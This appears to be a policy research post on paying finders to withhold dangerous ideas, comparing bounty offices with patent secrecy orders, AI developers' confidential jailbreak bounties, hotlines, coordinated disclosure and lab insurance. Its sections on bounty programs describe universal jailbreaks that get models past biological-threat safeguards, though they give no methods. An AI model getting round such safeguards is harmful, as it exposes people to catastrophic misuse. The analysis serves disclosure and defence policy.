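Suitable readers may be hard to find. A post on LessWrong proposed a private hub for AI alignment research that could also help others build more capable AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Different users would have permission to see different things, and some would have to spot connections and advise people who couldn't search the hub themselves.

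The post stressed that the hub would not be a "repository of doom" and therefore wouldn't need protection against kidnappers. A rival could more easily hire a senior researcher from another organisation than carry out a "spy movie" plot. That ease of hiring is also a good reason to worry about a bounty office, because its payment list would show rivals whom to recruit.

The author later asked about a dozen people in the field. Some thought the hub might be useful if enough people used it, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to be a coordinator. The author concluded that the hub would probably mean paying trusted experts to coordinate instead of doing research. Another user preferred one shared workspace without coordinators, which would save that effort but let every member read the ideas stored there.

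A dozen informal replies are weak evidence, and the hub offered no salary, whereas a bounty office could pay its examiners. But the office would deliberately collect the most dangerous material it could find, so it would need better security than the hub and examiners willing to keep secrets for life.

### Telling people that the office exists

Finders have to hear about the office before they can use it, but people who would misuse a dangerous idea may also learn from the advertising that such ideas are worth looking for. Niplav and the co-author list "attracting attention to the concept of infohazard" as another drawback, so they suggest telling only trusted people.

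Suppose 100 people have dangerous ideas, and hearing about the office lowers each person's chance of publishing from 30% to 20%. If a quiet message to 1,000 trusted people reaches five of the 100, it prevents an average of 0.5 publications. A campaign that reaches a million people might reach 80 of the 100 and prevent an average of eight.

Suppose the campaign prompts one listener in 100,000 to look for a dangerous idea to misuse. That makes ten new searchers, and if half succeed, five more ideas end up in the wrong hands. If publication and misuse are equally harmful, the campaign still looks better than the quiet message. At one listener in 50,000, ten more ideas end up in the wrong hands, and the campaign does more harm than good.

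Nobody knows the true proportion, but more publicity eventually stops helping. A campaign that reached ten million people could identify at most 20 more finders and prevent two more publications. But it might create ten times as many malicious searchers.

*The Journal of Dangerous Ideas* offers a more optimistic view of publicity. It proposes an openly advertised journal for dangerous ideas and suggests that bad actors might obtain fewer of them because more good actors would be searching. Sufficiently dangerous submissions would go to experts or the authorities instead of being published, though the proposal raises the question of "who watches the watchers?" As with software flaws, this argument is plausible only when finding an idea first lets someone prepare a defence.

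Hiding the office has drawbacks besides losing finders. A secret office can't print its weekly code in a newspaper, so outsiders can't check that it hasn't backdated entries. It is also easier to impersonate, because a finder who hears about it privately has no public address to compare with the one they were given.

The office could instead publish its name, contact details and basic rules, but not its highest prices or the fields that interest it most. It could then brief the people a worried researcher is likely to ask, such as journal editors, funders and university biosafety officers. They could mention the office to anyone unsure whether to publish a result, without asking what the result is. This would reach finders when they need advice and avoid a large public campaign, but someone working alone might never ask.

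## Where would a bounty do better than the alternatives?

In *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, Niplav and a co-author propose a bounty scheme that they reject for biosecurity but favour for AI capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable), because people in that field already publish hazards openly. Whether they are right depends on how often finders publish, how soon someone else finds the same idea, how much harm one leak does, and whether anyone can prepare a defence.

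### How often finders would publish

People who find something worrying about an AI system often make it public. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, note that outsiders who test AI models after release often put their results in journals, on preprint servers or on social media. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that many people look for ways around AI safeguards and share them on Twitter for fun. These findings concern existing models rather than ideas for building better ones, so they support the claim in Bad IDEA only indirectly. Biologists publish dangerous work too, such as the horsepox genome, but at least some of them choose not to.

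Suppose 100 people in AI research and 100 in biology each have a dangerous idea. Without a bounty, 90 of the AI researchers and five of the biologists would publish. A bounty lowers those numbers to 70 and two. The office can't tell who would have published, so it pays $50,000 to everyone who keeps quiet. All these numbers are invented.

| | AI research | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Would publish without a bounty | 90 | 5 |
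| Publish despite the bounty | 70 | 2 |
| People the office pays | 30 | 98 |
| Total cost | $1.5 million | $4.9 million |
| Cost per publication prevented | $75,000 | $1.6 million |

In biology, nearly all the money goes to people who would have kept quiet without it, and crowding out is a bigger danger than in AI research. If it leads just three of the 95 quiet biologists to publish, that cancels the benefit. In AI research only ten people would have kept quiet anyway, and even if all ten published, there would be 80 publications, compared with 90 without a bounty.

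Publication habits therefore favour a bounty for AI research, but "AI capabilities research" covers much of the field's output rather than a narrow class of dangerous ideas. If 10,000 papers a year qualified, the office would need $500 million a year to buy them all. So it would have to pick out the dangerous ones, but many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said independently that current definitions of dangerous AI capabilities are too vague.

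A bounty would also be hard to offer to AI companies, because they already guard their methods for commercial reasons. A company could register a training method it never meant to publish, then claim years of payment for keeping it secret. The office would probably have to limit the offer to academics and independent researchers.

### How soon others would find the idea

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reports the software flaws its models find to the software's maintainers and publishes them after a deadline. In November 2026 it announced that it would cut the deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the old deadline was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic no longer believes this, because if one model can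 find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

If flaws now resurface three times as fast, a deadline a third as long carries about the same risk. That is only one way to read the new policies, which don't measure how fast flaws resurface. But if the yearly rediscovery rate in the RAND study of secret exploits tripled, keeping an idea secret for twenty years would delay it by about 5.5 years on average instead of 11.7.

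Project Zero also argues that the severity of a flaw doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Bugcrowd's data, which show fewer duplicates among the most severe flaws, are evidence against this. If Project Zero is right, an office can't assume that the most dangerous ideas will stay hidden longest.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people rediscover a training method. Studies have compared how long freely downloadable AI models take to catch up with the best ones, but these measure whole models, not single ideas. A rival can catch up by using more computing power without finding the idea, or find the idea but lack the computers to use it.

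Suppose, though, that others find and publish AI ideas at a rate of 0.5 a year and biological ideas at 0.02 a year. Over twenty years, each publication that the AI bounty prevents is delayed by two years on average, or 40 years for all 20. The average for the biology bounty is 16.5 years, or 49 years for all three. The AI bounty prevents more publications but produces less total delay, because others rediscover AI ideas faster. It's still cheaper, at about $37,500 for each year of delay compared with $99,000, but a year's delay may be worth far more for a biological idea.

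### How much harm one leak does

Publishing a training method helps every rival that can use it, while a leak from the office might help only one. With a biological idea, a leak to one person may be enough to cause harm. Such a leak could even be worse than publication, because defenders wouldn't hear about the idea.

Suppose the office reads every idea it pays for, as it would under early payment, and one in ten later leaks. The AI bounty prevents 20 publications and leads to three leaks. If each leak does a tenth of the harm of a publication, the leaks barely reduce the bounty's benefit, and even if each does the full harm, the bounty still prevents much more harm than it causes. The biology bounty prevents only three publications and leads to about ten leaks, each as harmful as a publication. It would do more good than harm only if the office kept its leak rate below about 3%.

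Payment on publication would avoid these leaks, but it would give the 95 quiet biologists a reason to leak their own ideas, and again three of them would be enough to cancel the benefit. Either way, the pessimistic verdict on biosecurity looks right for a bounty on silence. The bounty also makes the problem worse by encouraging people to search for dangerous ideas, since a few hunters could easily produce more than three extra publications.

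### Whether defenders can act

Bad IDEA assesses whole fields, but payments for warnings need to be assessed separately. In software, defenders can do a great deal with an early warning. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, its most capable models for hacking. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. More than 33,000 flaws, including some that Anthropic found itself, have so far been rated critical or high severity.

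These figures are Anthropic's own, from a survey of some of its partners, and the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Anthropic has since given maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline, so at least some maintainers are struggling to keep up.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine how early warning might work in computer security and biology. In the computer security example, an AI developer discovers midway through training that a model is unusually good at attacking critical infrastructure. The government and the developer use the model to find and fix the weaknesses, so an adversary with a similar model achieves very little a year later. In the biology example, someone improves a freely available design tool enough to help people design pathogens, and governments track the progress and gradually develop countermeasures. A year's notice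 might be enough time to fix the infrastructure weaknesses but not to develop the biological countermeasures.

Some biological warnings can be put to use immediately, such as a dangerous DNA sequence that should be added to a screening list. A modest fixed fee for such warnings seems much safer than a bounty for silence. A new way to train AI systems has no comparable safeguard, so the office could only delay its spread.

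### Who else pays for secrecy

A bounty office would have competitors. The table compares them with the failures that a bounty would have to avoid.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What stays private | Failure it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | The government compensates the inventor | The invention | Paying more for more danger |
| AI developer's confidential bounty | The developer pays selected testers | Ways around its safeguards | Having to put a price on danger |
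| Confidential hotline | Nobody pays the caller | The caller's report | Hunting for money |
| Coordinated disclosure | Nobody pays the finder | An AI system's dangerous capability, until defenders have had time to respond | Attackers hearing first |
| Liability insurance | The laboratory pays an insurer | Nothing in particular | Rewarding people who create hazards |

### Patent secrecy orders

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* allows the government to order inventors to keep their inventions secret and lets the inventors claim compensation. When a private inventor applies for a patent and the patent office thinks that publication might harm national security, it lets the defence agencies inspect the application. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement, which goes in the file. If an agency concludes that publication would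 do harm, the patent office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent.

An order lasts up to a year, and the patent office renews it whenever the agency confirms that the national interest still requires it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

Under U.S. patent law (Title 35 of the U.S. Code), the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, both for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, if the agency thinks $400,000 is fair and the inventor thinks $1 million is, the agency can pay at most $300,000, and the inventor has to sue for the other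 $700,000.

This partly deals with Arrow's paradox. The agency reads the invention before paying for it, but a court can overrule the agency if its offer is too low. A bounty office could accept outside arbitration for the same purpose, but the arbitrator would then have to read the idea too.

But going to court is slow. The inventor in *Halpern v. United States* applied for a patent in 1945. In 1951 the patent office told him that fourteen of his claims were acceptable but the secrecy order still prevented a patent. He asked the Department of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force for compensation, and they eventually turned him down. He sued in April 1956, eleven years after applying. In July, officials reviewed the order again and kept it.

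Compensation depends on the inventor's losses and the government's use of the invention, not on how much harm it could do. An inventor therefore can't raise the payment just by making the invention more dangerous, as a finder could under Bad IDEA. But a purely harmful idea with no commercial value would earn little or nothing unless the government used it, so nobody has a reason under this system to report one. An inventor who breaks the order can also forfeit every claim based on the invention. A bounty office could put a similar term in its contracts, though it couldn't send anyone to prison.

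Agencies rarely let an invention go. The counts in Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* come from the patent office.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
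| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

Over the five years, agencies rescinded about 16 orders a year. At that rate, clearing the register would take 400 years, even with no new orders. Renewing an order costs an agency very little, and its officials have the same reason to be overcautious as a bounty examiner who rates danger. An office that paid finders for each year of silence would at least have a financial reason to check whether an idea still needed protecting.

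Waiting can also make the patent worthless. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether inventors had later patented any of the inventions released in 2018, the patent office had no record of any.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government backing (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so many of the people involved would presumably have had to keep quiet anyway. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 94 were of the type that protects classified information. Inventions under that type of order must be treated like any other classified material (Federal Register, 2025).

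The finders a bounty is meant for look more like the private inventors in the last column. Only 76 of the 674 new orders in those five years applied to them, and the Federation of American Scientists calls such orders "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain a private person's speech in advance. A bounty avoids this problem because the finder can refuse it. It could also reach people who never apply for a patent, either because their idea can't be patented or because they don't want a patent.

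### Confidential bounties at AI companies

Some AI developers already pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and keep them private. A universal jailbreak is a general way to get a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. In these programs, those are answers about biological threats.

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got through all five of its test questions. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

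Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that Anthropic's maximum reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. Participants may say that the program exists and that they are in it. They need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or the test questions, the safeguards or the names of other participants. But Anthropic may keep, share or publish what they submit.

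These programs avoid several of the problems with Bad IDEA. The developer can test a claim on its own system, and it only has to check whether the model answers the questions, and how accurately and in how much detail, rather than estimate how many people an idea could kill. It can also welcome induced search, as a company that fixes software bugs can. OpenAI's April offer paid the full reward only for the first success, so nobody had a reason to bring in friends or invent aliases.

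Bounties can still give researchers a reason to wait. OpenAI doubled its reward eleven weeks after opening applications, so someone who found a jailbreak in April and held it until July could have earned twice as much, provided nobody else claimed the first prize. If rewards keep rising, researchers may learn to wait for the next increase. OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws has a partial remedy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that when OpenAI raised those rewards, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. A bounty office that raised its fee for warnings could do the same.

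That security bounty can pay more than three times as much as the one for biological safeguards. The two involve different work, so the difference in pay doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about biological risk. But a break-in would hurt the company itself, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on others. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied AI safety bounties in 2023, expects market forces to produce some effort against catastrophic misuse, but less than would be best for society. An outside funder could help make up the shortfall by adding to a developer's rewards, without setting up an office.

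The programs also cover very little. Neither OpenAI's broader safety bounty nor Google's program pays for cases where a model merely produces forbidden content. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counts only six rewarded reports in OpenAI's broader program since July 2025, and an average payout of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. The most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But perhaps few people know about the program, or OpenAI interprets the rules strictly to save money. Outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts and rejects.

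### The public needs some of the evidence

Rethink Priorities objects that a confidential bounty can hide evidence that voters and officials need. It gives people who would have explored an AI model's weaknesses anyway a reason to take the developer's money instead of publishing a striking example of danger. Such examples could persuade policymakers to take AI risks seriously. The developer can fix the problem, but it can also stop people from hearing about it, and it may not be a good judge of whether they need the fix or the information more.

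It recommends that organisers announce a disclosure policy before anyone submits. For bounties open to the public, the default would be to publish every submission if safe, so a researcher would know that taking the reward delays publication but doesn't normally prevent it. For bounties where trusted people test private systems, it leaves open the possibility of never disclosing submissions.

This seems a good answer for a weakness that somebody can fix. Anthropic's terms go further than they need to, because they forbid participants to discuss even a resolved jailbreak without the company's consent. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model might still work on another company's, but that risk could justify a longer deadline rather than a consent requirement.

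The answer is much weaker when there is no defence, because it may never be safe to publish. An office could still release totals. The patent office does this with its secrecy orders, so the public knows that agencies imposed 356 in 2024 but not what the inventions were. An AI developer could likewise report how many serious jailbreaks it had paid for and how long each took to fix.

Publishing totals works less well for a small bounty office. If it announced that it had paid one finder in biology this year, at the top rate, people would try to guess who the finder was and what they had found. The office could instead publish figures that combine several years and fields. An outside auditor could also check whether the office was keeping reports secret to hide evidence of negligence by companies or governments, rather than to contain information hazards.

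### Hotlines and coordinated disclosure

The commenter who preferred an unpaid hotline to the existential-risk bounty had a point, because a hotline gives people no financial reason to search for dangerous ideas, exaggerate them, or delay reporting them. It also attracts fewer time-wasters. Rethink Priorities estimates that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, so a public prize of $1 million might attract 20,000 people.

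Suppose 100 people have a useful warning. A hotline receives warnings from 40 of them, along with 60 worthless reports. A bounty receives warnings from 60 of them, but only 5% of its reports are genuine, as happened at curl, so it receives 1,200 reports in total. If each report takes an expert two hours to read, the hotline requires 200 hours of reading and the bounty requires 2,400. That is 110 more hours of expert time for each of the bounty's 20 extra warnings, in addition to the payments. The bounty could still be worthwhile if one of those warnings prevents a disaster, but the hotline is the obvious place to start.

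Lack of payment isn't the only obstacle to reporting. O'Brien and colleagues found that people outside the American government had no clear place to send reports about dangerous AI capabilities. Companies feared that officials would leak their secrets. Researchers might break the law by testing whether a model could do something illegal, for example by making a controlled substance to see whether the instructions worked. Employees and contractors who had signed non-disclosure agreements had no whistleblower protection. For someone who fears prosecution, a legal promise not to prosecute might help where a $50,000 reward wouldn't.

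O'Brien and colleagues proposed coordinated disclosure, which copies the way software researchers report flaws. Finders, such as AI developers and independent researchers, tell a central coordinator about a dangerous capability. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA, to give them as much time as possible before the public hears. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to put the coordinator inside the government and strengthen reporting requirements. They built on a 2023 executive order that made some developers report test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

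Requiring reports works best for the few large companies that build the most capable models, because the government knows who they are and can ask. Paying them a bounty to tell officials what their own product can do would be strange. But the government can't require a report from a graduate student it doesn't know about, and a payment might encourage that student to come forward. O'Brien and colleagues suggest incentives for finders to report securely and privately, since giving more outsiders access to AI models also increases the number of people who could publish what they find.

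A separate bounty office that buys a warning has to find someone who can act on it and is willing to listen. If a coordinator with working contacts existed, it would avoid this problem. It could pay a small fixed fee for warnings from its own budget, and nobody would need to build a second store of dangerous information.

### Making risky laboratories pay

In 2017, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed requiring laboratories to carry liability insurance for the harm their risky research might do to other people. Unlike a bounty, which pays people to report hazards, this would charge laboratories for the risks they create. The premium would make dangerous projects more expensive, so researchers and funders would have a reason to choose safer ones.

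Finders can escape Bad IDEA's punishing formula by not claiming a bounty. An insurer, however, could charge a laboratory before the work begins, and a funder could refuse to pay for uninsured work.

Insurance still requires someone to estimate the danger. Suppose a pandemic would kill 20 million people and each death counts as $1 million of damage. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate gives risky flu research a one in 10,000 chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic, so the fair annual premium for one laboratory would be $2 billion. Using Fouchier's estimate of one in 33 billion, it would be about $600. The higher premium would force the laboratory to close, and the lower one would barely cover the insurer's administrative costs. No insurer could pay $20 trillion, so the policy would need a cap, and the laboratory would again have no financial reason to prevent damage above it.

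A laboratory buying insurance would want to understate the danger of its work, whereas a finder claiming a bounty would want to overstate it. If one organisation both insured a project and paid bounties for its hazardous results, it could require the same estimate of the danger for both, which would encourage honest estimates. This would work only for people who expect hazardous results and insure against them beforehand, so it would not cover a chemist who discovers something harmful by accident.

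### A bounty for waiting

These arrangements don't cover an independent researcher who has found a new way to train more capable AI systems and is ready to submit a paper about it. A defence agency is unlikely to see the method, because the researcher isn't applying for a patent. There is no faulty safeguard for a developer to fix, and a hotline can only advise the researcher not to publish.

If others will probably find the method within a few years, the office could pay the researcher to wait two years instead of staying silent for life, with a hash commitment to prove who had the idea first. Suppose the paper is worth $50,000 to the researcher, who discounts future money at 20% a year. A two-year wait then costs the researcher about $16,500. But with a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year, there is a 63% chance that somebody else publishes first, and if the researcher then gets no credit, the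 expected cost of waiting rises to about $38,000. Much of the price therefore depends on whether journals and employers would accept a dated hash as proof of priority, which the office could try to arrange before spending anything on bounties.

The fixed date also removes some of the worst incentives, because the finder can't earn more by leaking the idea or by holding out for another decade. And the office doesn't build up a debt that compounds for forty years. The office would still have to decide which papers were dangerous enough, and it might pay people who only claimed they had been about to publish. A finished draft is some evidence that they were, but it is weaker evidence than it used to be because AI systems can now write one quickly.

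The same contract would be a mistake for a biological idea that has no defence and that nobody else is likely to find. After two years the idea would be just as dangerous, and the researcher would be free to publish it.
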